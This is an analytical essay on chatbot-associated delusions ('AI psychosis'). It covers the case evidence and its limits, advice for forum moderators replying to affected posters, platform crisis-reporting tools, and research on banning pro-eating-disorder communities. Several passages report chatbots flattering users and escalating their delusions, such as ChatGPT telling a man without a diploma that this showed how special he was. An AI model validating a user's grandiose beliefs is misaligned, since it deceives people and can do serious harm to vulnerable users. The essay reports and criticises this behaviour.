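Psychosis often develops gradually, and a person may turn to a chatbot after strange experiences have begun but before seeing a doctor. This could explain why so many were in their first episode even though the chatbot rarely triggered the symptoms. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers". A chatbot that supplies a grand explanation could do considerable damage then, even if it did not start the illness.

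The low rate also helps explain why clinicians differ in how often they report seeing such cases. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Vanderbilt's clinicians noticed a rise, but even their large centre identified fewer than one case a month on average, so an individual psychiatrist could easily see none.

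### Interests and missing comparisons

Many of the people producing this evidence have a stake in the subject. Brisson co-wrote the analysis of the 185 reports and helped prepare the data, and runs an organisation that campaigns for regulation and has referred members to lawyers suing OpenAI. Morrin and a co-author receive OpenAI funding for separate mental health research. Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI and free use of OpenAI's and Google's models. They also thank Brisson and Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, for connecting them with participants. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the figures about their own products.

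There is no sign that anyone altered results to suit these interests. The King's College researchers coded the Human Line reports independently, and no payment depended on what they found. Moore and colleagues' findings are unflattering to OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues reported that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with greater potential to mislead or disempower them, which is awkward for Anthropic. Interests are more likely to have affected which cases reached the researchers and which questions people answered. Human Line's form for relatives, for example, listed harms to tick but no benefits.

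To show that chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to know how often similar people develop them without a chatbot, and more disclosure would not provide that comparison. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a controlled comparison, using language models that imitated Reddit users. Over long chats, delusional language increased in imitations of people who had often posted about experiences such as paranoia, and stayed level or declined in imitations of similar people who had not. This suggests who may be vulnerable, but both groups talked to a chatbot, so it does not show what would have happened without one. The researchers make no clinical claims.

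Even so, the collected cases are good evidence that the pattern exists. Prophetic identities and escalating validation also appear in the Claude conversations, which Sharma and colleagues sampled at random rather than through a support group. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a clinical case that follows much the same course as those in the Stanford interviews. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensively for a master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on deeply personal matters. Within eight weeks he believed he had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs, and he contacted several politicians. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

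Moderators can learn from cases like this what an AI delusion may look like and how serious it can become. But the cases don't show how many of the people who post about a breakthrough are delusional, because people who were harmless or merely mistaken had no reason to send their stories to Human Line.

Individual cases are weaker evidence about cause, even when doctors examine the patient. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a case in which AI-related and drug-induced psychosis occurred together, so it is hard to say what the chatbot contributed. Østergaard's patient had no history of drug use, physical illness or mental illness in himself or his family, and ChatGPT had consistently reinforced his beliefs. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It does, but mania makes people more active and talkative, so some of his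 eight weeks of intense use may have been an early symptom of it.

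## What kind of reply helps, and what is beyond volunteers?

People who reply to a post claiming that a chatbot has awakened must do so without knowing whether the poster is ill. No published study appears to have compared different replies to AI delusions. The best substitute is advice from clinicians who treat psychosis, but most of it is for relatives, who know the person and can keep trying for months.

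In *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, Gavin quotes Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist who founded a University of Michigan clinic for people with psychosis. Taylor recommends asking questions and listening without judgement. People who are developing psychosis may feel that the world, and especially their family, is against them, and they tend to shut people out. Once they are talking, a relative can offer "gentle counterarguments" or suggest comparing the answers of different chatbots. Relatives should stay in contact so that they are there when the person might agree to give up the chatbot. This advice is an experienced clinician's judgement, and nobody seems to have tested it on a forum.

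### Four replies to the same post

Suppose this post appears on a general technology forum. Both the post and the replies discussed below are invented.

> I've talked to my chatbot every night for three weeks and last night she woke up. She picked her own name. She says I'm the first person who ever really heard her. My sister keeps telling me to go to bed. Has this happened to anyone else?

One user writes, "Congratulations, your autocomplete loves you. Take your meds." This goes against Taylor's recommendations and gives the poster, who asked a sincere question, a reason to shut out this user as well as the sister. Ridicule is also the easiest reply to write, and even moderators, such as those of r/accelerate, have resorted to it.

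Another user writes, "Mine woke up in April. Trust her, and don't let your sister spoil this." The poster will probably keep talking to this person, so the reply achieves part of what Taylor wants. But it also gives the poster a reason to spend more time with the chatbot and less with the sister, the only person in the story who has noticed the lost sleep. People who don't want to hurt anyone can make a weaker version of the same mistake by writing "I'm so happy for you."

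A direct refutation might read, "Language models predict text. Nothing woke up, and lots of people have received messages like yours." If the poster is puzzled, that may be all they need, and a vague, soothing answer would be rather condescending. If the belief is fixed, the refutation comes too early, because Taylor puts listening before counterarguments.

Even a friend can find it hard to persuade someone in an AI-related crisis. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes two friends under the names David and Michael. Michael asked on social media for a second opinion on some code, and David offered to look. None of it worked. Michael then sent thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations that mixed code with spirituality and quantum physics. David, who had had many deep conversations with Michael, asked how anyone could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying. But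 Michael treated the supposed discovery as obvious, and David felt he was talking to a cult member. A stranger who posts a two-line correction has no such relationship and much less room to explain. Trials of factual argument with people who believe conspiracy theories show more about what evidence can do.

The last reply shows concern without endorsing the belief: "That sounds like an intense three weeks. I don't think the chatbot has woken up, though I can see why it felt that way. How much are you sleeping? Is your sister worried?" This fits Taylor's advice best. It asks about things the poster has already mentioned, so it doesn't sound like an unprompted diagnosis, and it treats the sister as someone worth listening to.

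It is debatable whether the reply should include the sentence of disagreement. LEAP, the method that members of the Human Line Project use, starts from points of agreement, and a blunt "I don't think so" could end the conversation. But a forum post has other readers. Some may be wondering about their own chatbots and could easily take silence for agreement. One short, calm sentence is probably the best compromise. If the poster asks "Do you believe me?", an honest answer is that the experience was clearly real to the poster but the replier explains it differently.

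Eom and colleagues found that some people with AI companions resent strangers who try to rescue them, and most of those people were not in crisis. Someone who offers help and gets an irritated answer should probably accept it and leave the offer open.

If the conversation continues, the person replying can suggest asking a different chatbot. Taylor told Gavin that in some cases this, or time away from the original chatbot, led the delusion to fade, but he gave no figures. His team has begun testing how common chatbots respond to delusional statements and has found wide variation, so the result may depend on which one the person tries. The precautions in LessWrong's reality check, such as using a new account and neutral wording, make sense here too.

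### How three people came to doubt

Three members of Human Line have publicly described how their delusions ended. Bond reports in *AI chatbots upended their lives. They found support from each other* that Allan Brooks began by chatting to ChatGPT about mathematics as he might have with a professor at a dinner party. When it told him he was inventing a new mathematical framework, he objected that he hadn't graduated from high school. The chatbot replied that this showed how special he was. He came to believe that he had found a message from aliens and that ChatGPT was sentient.

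Brooks had therefore raised a sensible objection himself, and the chatbot had responded with a compliment. He was shaken when he contacted government authorities about the security threats that ChatGPT said he had uncovered and nobody answered. If the danger had been as great as he believed, someone should have replied. He then confronted ChatGPT, and it admitted that none of it was real.

Silence will not help everyone. Someone with a persecutory belief could take the same unanswered emails, or an unexplained ban, as proof of a cover-up. Ignoring a post is therefore risky, although busy moderators often end up doing it.

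Chad Nicholls believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. He told Harrison Dupré that at the worst point he was talking to it from 6 a.m. until 2 a.m., through a headset he kept on. Then he saw Brooks on CNN and noticed that ChatGPT had made very similar claims to both of them. "What are the odds?" he thought. After that, he found it harder to believe ChatGPT's claim that he alone was qualified for his mission.

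The man NPR calls James had moved from philosophy to believing that ChatGPT was alive and that he had to free it from OpenAI. He spent $900 on a computer to do this and kept the mission secret. A few paragraphs into a New York Times article about Brooks, he recognised what had happened to him. He sent the article to some friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how far it had gone, so they had never had the chance to argue with him. They replied one by one with messages like "oh, sorry, man", he told Bond, and by then a few words of sympathy were enough.

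Nicholls and James both saw their own experience in someone else's because they recognised the way the chatbot had behaved. The subject doesn't have to match, since Brooks's delusion was about mathematics while James wanted to rescue a digital being. People who read a story like Brooks's can compare it with their own chats in private, without anyone waiting for them to admit they were wrong. Someone replying to a post could link to an account by a person who has gone public, perhaps with a note that it sounded familiar.

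This idea is promising, but there is very little evidence for it. All three men are in the same support group, and they reconstructed their reasons afterwards. Two of them changed their minds because of the third, so these are closer to one story known to have persuaded two people than to three independent cases. The story also fails to persuade many people, judging by the emails Brooks gets from those who are still certain of their beliefs.

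Leaving a delusion can itself be dangerous. Brooks felt deeply ashamed and had suicidal thoughts when he learned that his discoveries were false. He told The Hustle that going from "world-saving genius" to ordinary life was "a pretty far crash." A user who wins an argument with someone like Brooks may leave just when that person most needs company. Anyone who sets out to change a stranger's mind should be ready to check on them the next day, or at least tell them where to find people who have been through the same thing. If they can't do either, a gentler reply would be safer.

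### What research on nearby problems adds

There is more research on how people reply to suicidal posts. In *The Language of Social Support in Social Media*, De Choudhury and Kıcıman (2017) asked whether the wording of comments on Reddit was linked to whether people later posted on r/SuicideWatch, a suicide support forum. They compared two groups of 440 users who had posted on mental health subreddits between February and August 2014. The first group went on to post on r/SuicideWatch in the next three months. The second group used the same subreddits but did not post on r/SuicideWatch during those months.

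The obvious problem is that people in worse trouble attract different comments. To reduce it, the researchers estimated how likely each user was to receive a given word or two-word phrase, judging by everything the user had written and received before. They sorted users into ten layers by that likelihood and compared people only within a layer. The effect of a phrase is then

Σ wₛ(Tₛ − Cₛ)

where Tₛ is the share of people in layer s who received the phrase and later posted on r/SuicideWatch, Cₛ is the same share among those who didn't receive it, and wₛ is the layer's weight. Two raters read pairs of posts to check that the people in each layer really were alike. In the lowest three layers they often weren't, so the researchers dropped those.

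The researchers then read 200 comments containing the phrases with the largest effects. Of the comments whose wording was linked to less posting on r/SuicideWatch, 31% offered esteem (respect for the person or confidence in them) and 23% offered "network support" (telling the person that others in the group had been through the same thing). Of those linked to more posting there, 40% only acknowledged the person's feelings and another 23% gave information or advice.

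These findings are too uncertain to use as a script for replies. Receiving the phrase "I care" was associated with a 55-point rise in the chance of later posting on r/SuicideWatch, and "stay strong" with a 52-point rise. People probably write these phrases to those who are visibly worse off, and the study's matching missed part of that difference. The kind words themselves are unlikely to be the cause. The evidence for protective phrases is even weaker. Of the 20 words and phrases listed as lowering the risk, only two are statistically significant by the usual test (a z-score below −1.96), even though the researchers screened more than 11,000. De Choudhury and Kıcıman decline to make strong causal claims. Posting on r/SuicideWatch is also an ambiguous outcome, because someone who posts there is asking for help.

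Esteem support is also risky for someone with a grandiose delusion. "You have great potential" may comfort a person who feels worthless, but someone who thinks they are a prophet has been hearing it from a chatbot for weeks. Network support suits these cases better. Telling them "Other people here have been through this" offers company and, as Nicholls found, can also undermine their belief that they were chosen.

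Volunteers with too many posts to answer may want a chatbot to write the replies. *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025) examined AI-written responses to suicidal posts. The AI improved the structure of the responses, but experts found that they still fell short on personal, deeply empathetic support. A further objection is that someone with an AI delusion may already be getting most of their conversation from a chatbot.

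Groups for people who hear voices deal with experiences closer to psychosis. In *It Was Like a Little Family*, Branitsky, Bowe and colleagues (2026) followed nine National Health Service patients in Britain who joined an online group for six months. Two clinical psychologists and a researcher with lived experience ran the group. It had no set agenda, and members attended between 5 and 23 meetings.

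Older members, who had often heard voices for decades, mostly came for connection, while younger members, whose voices had started more recently, mostly wanted techniques and tended to keep their cameras off. One of the younger men learned from the group that he could say no to his voices. This is a guess from a very small group, but if people with a recent AI delusion are like the younger members, practical information may suit them better than an invitation to share their feelings, and some will want to read for a while before they say anything.

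Support also had side effects. A man the researchers call Malcolm compared the group to "a little family", but during the breaks his voices told him that the others hated him and that he shouldn't go back. A woman felt exposed with her camera on when almost everyone else had theirs off. Both stayed and reported benefits. The woman who had run the group conducted all eight final interviews, which may have made complaints awkward, and there was no comparison group. In *A qualitative analysis of experiences in veteran voices and visions groups*, Akouri-Shan, Leathem and colleagues (2026) studied 24 members of five similar groups for American veterans through interviews before the groups began and after 8 and 16 weeks. Repeated interviews rely less on memory, but they still can't measure how much a group helped.

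Neither the Reddit study nor the British one tested replies to AI delusions. Unlike strangers replying on Reddit, the British group had two clinical psychologists present, and health service rules required its organisers to keep notes and report risks.

### What volunteers cannot know or do

A moderator usually has only a username and some posts. They don't know, and can't easily find out, the person's name or town, whether the person takes medication, or whether anyone else is in the house. Discord will not give a user's contact details or location to anyone but the account holder, although police can ask for them. This rule protects users from harassers, and people with AI companions have had good reason to want it. But it also means that a volunteer who is certain someone is in danger can't send an ambulance to the person's home and can only pass on the username and posts.

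Volunteers also struggle to tell a delusion from an unusual opinion. An expert in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* explains that psychiatrists spend three or four years in residency, and specialists several more, partly to learn that distinction. A moderator may insult a harmless eccentric by telling them to see a psychiatrist, or may treat someone seriously ill as an eccentric and move on. The concerned reply is reasonable in both cases, because it's fine to ask anyone who has been up every night for three weeks how they are sleeping.

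A poster who is asked questions in public, though, may reveal details about their diagnosis, medication or marriage that they would never have shared if they were well, and search engines and other users may keep copies. A private message avoids this, but it leaves one volunteer alone with a person in crisis, and nobody else would notice if the conversation went badly. Two moderators could share a team inbox, which keeps the exchange out of public view and means neither has to handle it alone.

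The work can also be relentless. If a forum receives eight posts a day like the invented one, which was about LessWrong's average in mid-2025, a moderator who spends 20 minutes reading and carefully answering each one will work two hours and forty minutes a day, unpaid, before anyone writes back. Long chatbot transcripts can add far more reading. If Michael's transcripts had run to 2,000 pages, David would have needed more than 33 hours to read them at a minute a page.

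Volunteers shouldn't feel obliged to read everything a poster shares. They can ask the poster to describe what happened in a few sentences of their own, which saves time and gives a better idea of how the person is. Samaritans' *Communicating with users in distress*, guidance from a British suicide-prevention charity, recommends templates for sites with many users and more personal messages for smaller ones. Templates are quicker and keep the tone consistent, and the charity advises developing them with experts. A good template can also spare a tired moderator from writing a new kind reply each time. It might seem impersonal to someone who thinks they have been specially chosen, so a sentence about the actual post is worth adding.

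Moderators of other high-risk forums, such as those for people who use drugs, also have to judge danger quickly, and the platform's rules do not always fit what would keep their members safe. Many turn to subreddits for moderators to ask for advice or vent. Those subreddits would be a sensible place to share templates for AI delusions too, since a moderator of a physics forum may see only a few cases a month and have no teammates with experience of them.

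The 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* encourages moderators to contact users who seem at risk, following a process the community has agreed on beforehand, but advises them not to act as mental health professionals. The conversation should lead towards a crisis line or local care. This advice is about suicide, but the same limit on the moderator's role makes equal sense for delusions.

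### Do the platforms' crisis tools cover psychosis?

In March 2020, Reddit partnered with Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text, and began letting users report someone they were worried about. The Next Web's *Reddit partners with an SMS hotline to help users expressing suicidal thoughts* (2020) described the original version. According to the 988 Lifeline, a user now opens the menu beside a post or comment, chooses "Report" and then "Self-harm or suicide", and confirms. Reddit then contacts the person confidentially to put them in touch with a counsellor.

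Some Redditors disliked the idea from the start. One user quoted in The Daily Dot's *Crisis line offers mediation for Redditors* thought that speaking freely and "finding caring voices" was far more valuable than being referred to a specialist. The complaint has some merit if people use the report button instead of replying, but they can do both.

On Discord, users can report a message and select "Self-harm", and the company's safety team reviews it. Discord says it may contact the authorities, but it also asks users to call them directly in an emergency. It links people outside the United States to a directory of helplines in more than 100 countries.

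Both reporting routes are for self-harm and suicide. The 988 Lifeline's instructions include no equivalent route for psychosis on either platform, and Discord's mental health page does not mention psychosis. According to Discord's *Crisis Text Line* page, a crisis can be "any painful emotion", so someone frightened by their own thoughts could use the service. But the app shows the service's number to people who report a message for self-harm, and a calm, happy person who believes their chatbot is a god is unlikely to look for it.

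The rules on what other users may say have the same gap. Discord's *Suicide and Self-Harm Policy Explainer* tells users not to discourage anyone from seeking treatment for self-harm. That wording doesn't cover a reply urging someone with an AI delusion to ignore their doctor, which could do just as much damage.

The self-harm report is the right tool when someone with an AI delusion also mentions suicide or self-harm, including while feeling ashamed after the delusion. Otherwise a direct message from a moderator is better. If the person has said nothing about suicide, the report will send them a message implying that somebody thinks they are suicidal, and they won't know who sent it. This may only confuse them, but it could alarm someone who already suspects that others are watching them.

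A separate option for "seems to have lost touch with reality" would be simple to add to the report menu, but deciding what should happen next would be harder. Crisis counsellors would need training to handle these reports, and hostile users could use the option to report anyone whose religion or politics they disliked. A modest version could send moderators a suggested message and a list of local services, and let them decide what to do.

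### When a post needs professional or emergency help

A strange belief on its own is not an emergency. To assess suicide risk, Crisis Text Line (2020) asks texters whether they have suicidal thoughts, a plan, the means and an imminent time in mind. It treats the case as an emergency when all four are present and the counsellor cannot calm the situation. Volunteers shouldn't try to make this assessment themselves, but knowing the criteria helps them recognise how urgent a post is. A post with a plan and a time is much more urgent than one about life feeling pointless.

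These questions can miss the dangers of a delusion. A person may have no wish to die and still stop eating, or set out to confront someone the chatbot has named as an enemy. Taylor's threshold is wider, since it includes harm to others and poor self-care as reasons for a "more forceful intervention". Combined with the crisis lines' advice, it suggests roughly the following:

| What the person describes | What a volunteer can reasonably do |
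|---|---|
| An unusual belief, with normal sleep, meals and contact with other people | Reply with concern and offer an explanation or someone else's public account |
| Several nights with little sleep, large sums spent, a job abandoned or prescribed medicine stopped | Urge them to see a doctor soon and to involve someone who knows them offline |
| Thoughts of suicide without signs of immediate danger | Contact them directly, give them a crisis line and use the platform's self-harm report |
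| A suicide attempt, an imminent plan, a threat to someone else or serious self-neglect | Call the emergency services, then report it to the platform |

The signs that call for a doctor are the least settled part of the table. Crisis lines say little about sleeplessness or reckless spending, but both appear repeatedly in the collected cases, and psychosis is easier to treat early. People may also be more willing to accept a suggestion to see a doctor if it is about their sleep. The poster in the invented example would probably refuse to talk to a psychiatrist about whether the chatbot is awake, but might admit to being exhausted.

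In the United States, 911 is the number for immediate danger, and the 988 Lifeline takes calls, texts and online chats from people in crisis and those worried about them. Taylor also mentions local crisis intervention teams and psychiatric emergency services. If the danger is not immediate and one of these is available, it may frighten a person with persecutory beliefs less than a police car would. In Britain, Samaritans' *How to support someone you're worried about* gives 999 as the number for immediate danger. For other worries about someone online, it suggests offering support if you feel comfortable, telling someone you trust and reporting the post to the platform.

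Volunteers often hesitate to call emergency services because they know so little about the person. Discord advises contacting the authorities anyway, since investigators can obtain details that it will not release to other users. The caller should have the username, a link to the post and the time it appeared. The person's older posts may also mention a town, an employer or a relative. The caller should give those details to the emergency services but not post them in the thread.

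## What did banning pro-eating-disorder content achieve?

Pro-eating-disorder content presents eating disorders as desirable or describes ways to sustain them. Many of the people who post it have an eating disorder themselves. Companies have been removing it for about 25 years, which is the longest record of how websites handle posts from people who are ill. As a result, there is much more research on these bans than on bans of people with AI delusions, although hardly any of it is experimental.

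AOL and Yahoo began banning pro-eating-disorder sites in 2001 and 2002, as Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro recount in *Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (2013). Yahoo removed more than 100 of them in 2001, according to a press article reposted by REDEF. In February 2012, HuffPost published an exposé of Tumblr blogs devoted to "thinspiration", pictures and quotes meant to inspire viewers to be thin. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had announced restrictions. Tumblr's rule, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happened to ‘Self-Harm Blogs’ After Tumblr Banned Them?*, prohibited posts urging readers to "embrace anorexia" but encouraged supportive conversation with people who were ill or recovering. Instagram stopped users from searching for certain tags.

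Tubaro reports in *“Pro” ana?* (2014) that a group of Italian MPs proposed fines and jail terms in June 2014 for people who write pro-anorexia websites. French and British politicians had tried to pass restrictive laws several years earlier.

Reddit banned r/proED on 15 November 2018 for content encouraging physical harm, and closed some related subreddits around the same time. TikTok has prohibited the promotion of disordered eating since May 2024. In June 2025 it blocked searches for the hashtag #SkinnyTok under pressure from the French government, as Khatsenkova (2025) reported for Euronews. TikTok said the tag had "become linked to unhealthy weight loss content", according to The Star's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after European regulators raise concerns* (2025). Three weeks after TikTok's announcement, Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists*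 (2025) described similar content still on the app.

### What people did when Instagram blocked their tags

Instagram users responded to the blocked tags by changing the spelling. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech found that the variety of altered tags grew after the restrictions. Posts under these tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders (Georgia Tech, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, 2016). Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues later examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that the altered spellings became more frequent over time (*Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, 2017).

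This is good evidence that people can get around a list of blocked words, but weaker evidence that the block made anyone more ill. The most committed users had the most reason to learn the new spellings, so posts under those tags would have looked darker than average even if nobody's condition had changed. People may also have used odd spellings for other reasons. Stewart and colleagues point out that distinctive language helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

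People who post about recovering from eating disorders also use spellings that can evade filters. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) found misspelled tags on TikTok that led to recovery videos. The people posting them may have feared that the ordinary spellings would get their videos removed. A filter that looks only for words can therefore push people who are trying to get better to use the same misspellings as people who share harmful tips.

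None of this research measured how the block affected people who had never heard of these communities. A teenager who searched Instagram for an ordinary word that had been blocked would no longer have found the posts tagged with it, and would have needed to know an altered spelling to find the rest. Making the content harder for newcomers to find is probably the main benefit of blocking tags. That benefit could be large, since one survey found that 12% of Belgian schoolgirls in three year groups had viewed pro-anorexia content.

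Blocking a search term doesn't change what a platform recommends. In *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, Gerrard (2018) points to recommendation systems as another way this material circulates. Lerman and colleagues cite an audit that found TikTok recommended far more harmful videos about eating disorders to users with an eating disorder than to other users.

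Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags, but showing them links to organisations that can help and suggesting recovery-related words in the search box. This would protect newcomers less but might reach people who were already looking. Some evidence supports adding an obstacle without removing anything. In *Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Recovery Photo Sharing* (2012), Yom-Tov, Fernandez-Luque and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a warning shown before a pro-anorexia site reduced exposure to it. They expected such measures to work better on people who had not yet started than on those already involved.

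### Do bans make these communities more closed?

The best-known argument against bans is that they drive the remaining users into tighter groups. Casilli and colleagues based it on two maps of French-language websites about anorexia and bulimia, made by following links between sites. They found 559 sites in March 2010 and 593 in March 2012. Only 296 sites appeared on both maps, so nearly half of the original sites had gone, but new ones had more than replaced them.

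The surviving sites had more links than the others, and most of these stayed within one cluster. Fewer sites connected clusters than two years before. Casilli and colleagues concluded that a health campaign could have spread from the middle of the network in 2010, but by 2012 the middle was "virtually deserted". In a blog post on the same project, *Banning pro-ana websites*, Casilli called this the "toothpaste tube effect", because squeezing a tube moves the paste without getting rid of it.

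The maps can't show what the bans of 2012 did. Tumblr and Pinterest announced their rules in February and March of that year, just as the researchers were making the second map, and the mapping software covered social networks poorly. Smithsonian Magazine reported that censorship had changed the make-up of eating-disorder blogs but not their number. That matches the French figures, but if it is based on them, it isn't evidence about Tumblr. The maps may show a reaction to earlier pressure, such as the attempts to pass a law and the growing caution of companies that hosted blogs. Even this is uncertain, because the researchers didn't map blogs on an uncontroversial subject, such as knitting, to check whether half of those also disappeared within two years.

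Lerman and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that moderation can break up harmful groups without destroying emotional support. They collected 2.6 million tweets from late 2022 and early 2023, about 15,000 TikTok videos, and posts and comments from 46 subreddits. On Twitter, which did little to stop pro-eating-disorder content, several large groups of pro-anorexia users mostly retweeted one another. On Reddit and TikTok, which moderated more strictly, discussions of eating disorders were more about recovery and more connected to ordinary subjects such as fitness and body image. On all three platforms, people vented and others comforted them.

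Their comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moderation. On Twitter the researchers linked individual users who retweeted each other, while on Reddit they linked whole subreddits whose members mentioned other subreddits. A forum with thousands of members will nearly always look better connected than one person. The Reddit data also start in January 2019, shortly after Reddit banned r/proED, so they can't be compared with the period before the ban. Reddit had already banned 71 of the 1,950 subreddits in the network, and the remaining ones would look healthier even if every banned user had moved to another website.

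Researchers found closed clusters both in France, where they blamed censorship, and on Twitter, where they blamed the lack of it. Perhaps people who share a stigmatised habit tend to form closed groups under either policy. Bans may plausibly concentrate the remaining users, but these two studies don't establish whether bans cause or prevent such clustering.

### r/proED before and after the ban

Reddit had some reason to think r/proED was dangerous. In *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* (2021), Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer followed 1,170 members over the 15 months before the ban, using the height, current weight and target weight that members could display beside their usernames. On average, these members lost weight throughout, at a predicted rate of 0.087 points of body mass index a week, or roughly 240 grams for someone 165 cm tall. Members who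 posted more lost more weight. Even members who were already severely underweight kept losing weight, and on average members also lowered their target weights.

The paper's title attributes the weight loss to the community, but the data don't establish that. People who want to lose weight are more likely to join such a forum, and they may post most when they are dieting hardest. The researchers had no similar group outside r/proED for comparison. Of the 5,372 users who displayed figures, they also had to leave out 4,101 who had reported their weight only once, and someone who is losing weight has more reason to update the number. Feldhege and colleagues called the possible benefits of such forums "negligible" by comparison, but they didn't measure any benefits. Their study is still the most direct evidence that people came to physical harm while taking part, though it doesn't show how much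 of that harm the forum caused.

Members wrote in a petition against the bans, *reddit staff bring back our eating disorder communities*, that they did not promote harm and that many people had recovered with the community's help. Some people with eating disorders use "pro-ED" to mean supporting people with the disorder, not the disorder itself. But *Profiling Commenters on Mental Health–Related Online Forums* found that only 10% of discussions on r/proED between May 2015 and January 2018 contained the word "recovery" or a related word, compared with 50% on r/EatingDisorders. This is only a rough measure of support, because someone can support a friend who is ill without using those words.

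Some of the conversation moved to another subreddit. *Eating Disorders Subreddits*, an exploratory analysis on a researcher's own website, trained a statistical model to tell r/proED's posts from those of three other forums about eating disorders. On posts written after the ban, the model misclassified about 12% of those on r/EDAnonymous as r/proED posts, against about 4% on r/EatingDisorders. r/EDAnonymous later had more than 80,000 members, over twice as many as r/proED when it closed. The analysis compared words rather than tracking users, so it can't show how many of r/EDAnonymous's members came from r/proED.

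Displacement, the movement of banned users or content to other places online, may have been a partial success here, although it is usually described as a failure of bans. The model could still distinguish most posts on r/EDAnonymous from those on r/proED, and moderators who have just seen Reddit close a similar forum have a strong reason to enforce stricter rules. But the people who wanted the most dangerous material had the least reason to join a stricter forum, and nobody seems to have counted how many went somewhere with no moderators.

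### What the banned users lost

For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders about having their posts, accounts or communities removed. They also drew on two years of observation on Instagram, Reddit, Tumblr and smaller forums. Many of the losses people described were practical. One woman had used her old posts as a diary and, while recovering, reread them to see how much less often she had obsessive thoughts. She also missed other members' posts about what to do on a day when she felt unable to eat, which disappeared with the rest of r/proED when it was banned.

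Others lost people to talk to. One participant became depressed after Tumblr deleted her account, because she lost contact with the few users who used to check on her. A former member of r/proED wrote after the ban that they had been trying to recover and now felt like purging. Another woman, who was trying to regain weight, felt "unworthy to be seen" after Instagram removed her selfie because she looked too thin.

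A helpline number did not make up for this. When the fitness app MyFitnessPal closed an account that one woman had kept for nearly a decade, it gave her the number of an eating disorders charity. She felt insulted, and took the message as "Now please go away". The number may well be useful to someone who is ready to call it, but because it came with a ban, it seems to have felt like part of the rejection. Chancellor's proposal might avoid this problem, because it would show people the links without taking anything away.

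The interviews also contain signs that moderation worked, although Feuston and colleagues present them mostly as harms. One participant stopped posting thinspiration for fear of another ban and kept it in a private archive. A second immediately opened a new Instagram account but posted less intense material there. A third ran a subreddit that had been gaining hundreds of subscribers every few weeks until Reddit quarantined it, putting it behind a warning screen and hiding it from search results. New subscriptions then practically stopped, and existing members felt watched and talked less. These changes benefited vulnerable strangers who might have come across the posts, but they harmed people who were ill.

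A less obvious drawback is the loss of some harm-reduction advice, which helps people limit the physical damage while they still have the disorder. One woman credited such advice with saving her teeth. Communities used to share it freely, but the moderators of at least one subreddit now restrict it, partly because they fear Reddit will close them down too. In several of the studies reviewed in *The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content*, young people also described learning how to avoid some of the suffering on the same sites where they learned how to hide their symptoms. Moderators can't easily keep the first kind of advice while removing the second, particularly when a company is watching them.

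Interviews like these show how a ban can hurt people, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Feuston and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced the removal of something, and those who were relieved to lose an account, or had since lost interest, were less likely to volunteer. The researchers also took a side, printing the names of the banned subreddits as "a form of activism".

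Some independent evidence supports the worry about losing touch with people who could accept help. A systematic review, *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females*, summarises an analysis of more than 57,000 posts on a large pro-anorexia forum. The forum's users seemed depressed and had high rates of self-harm and attempted suicide. They were also significantly more interested in treatment than users of the other sites in the analysis.

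### Can users from the other side talk people out of it?

The photo site Flickr had large numbers of pro-anorexia and pro-recovery users in 2012, and they could comment on each other's pictures. Yom-Tov and colleagues classified 319 users as pro-anorexia and 172 as pro-recovery. They counted users as having stopped if they posted no pictures related to anorexia for at least three months but continued to post other pictures. Among pro-anorexia users, 61% stopped when the comments came from other pro-anorexia users, after 225 days on average, while 46% stopped when the comments came from pro-recovery users, after 329 days. The researchers concluded that pro-recovery comments were counterproductive and entrenched people in their position.

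Other numbers in the same paper make that conclusion doubtful. Pro-recovery users also took longer to stop when other pro-recovery users commented (533 days against 366), and the increase was about 46% in both groups. Entrenchment can't explain why pro-recovery users would take longer to stop after hearing from people who agree with them. It seems more likely that pro-recovery users commented on accounts that were going to last longer anyway.

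The researchers also fitted a model that predicted when a user would next post a relevant picture. Pro-anorexia users posted slightly more when they had received more pro-recovery comments in the previous 30 days. They posted less when they had received more of these comments in total, and this association was about twice as strong. A burst of criticism may provoke a few defiant pictures but have no lasting effect, or even a good one. Users could also delete comments they disliked, so the data leave out some of the most hostile exchanges.

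Users who stopped posting had not necessarily recovered, as Yom-Tov and colleagues acknowledge. They may have become too ill to post or moved to another site. The study gives moderators a reason not to send crowds of well-meaning members to argue with someone, but it doesn't show that a single considerate reply does harm.

### Separating recovery from promotion

Most of the argument over bans would disappear if a forum could remove posts that promote eating disorders and keep those that support people who have them, but the two are hard to tell apart. Gerrard asks when photographs showing visible bones become "too bony", whether posting such a picture is promotion in itself, and whether viewers would judge a man's body the same way.

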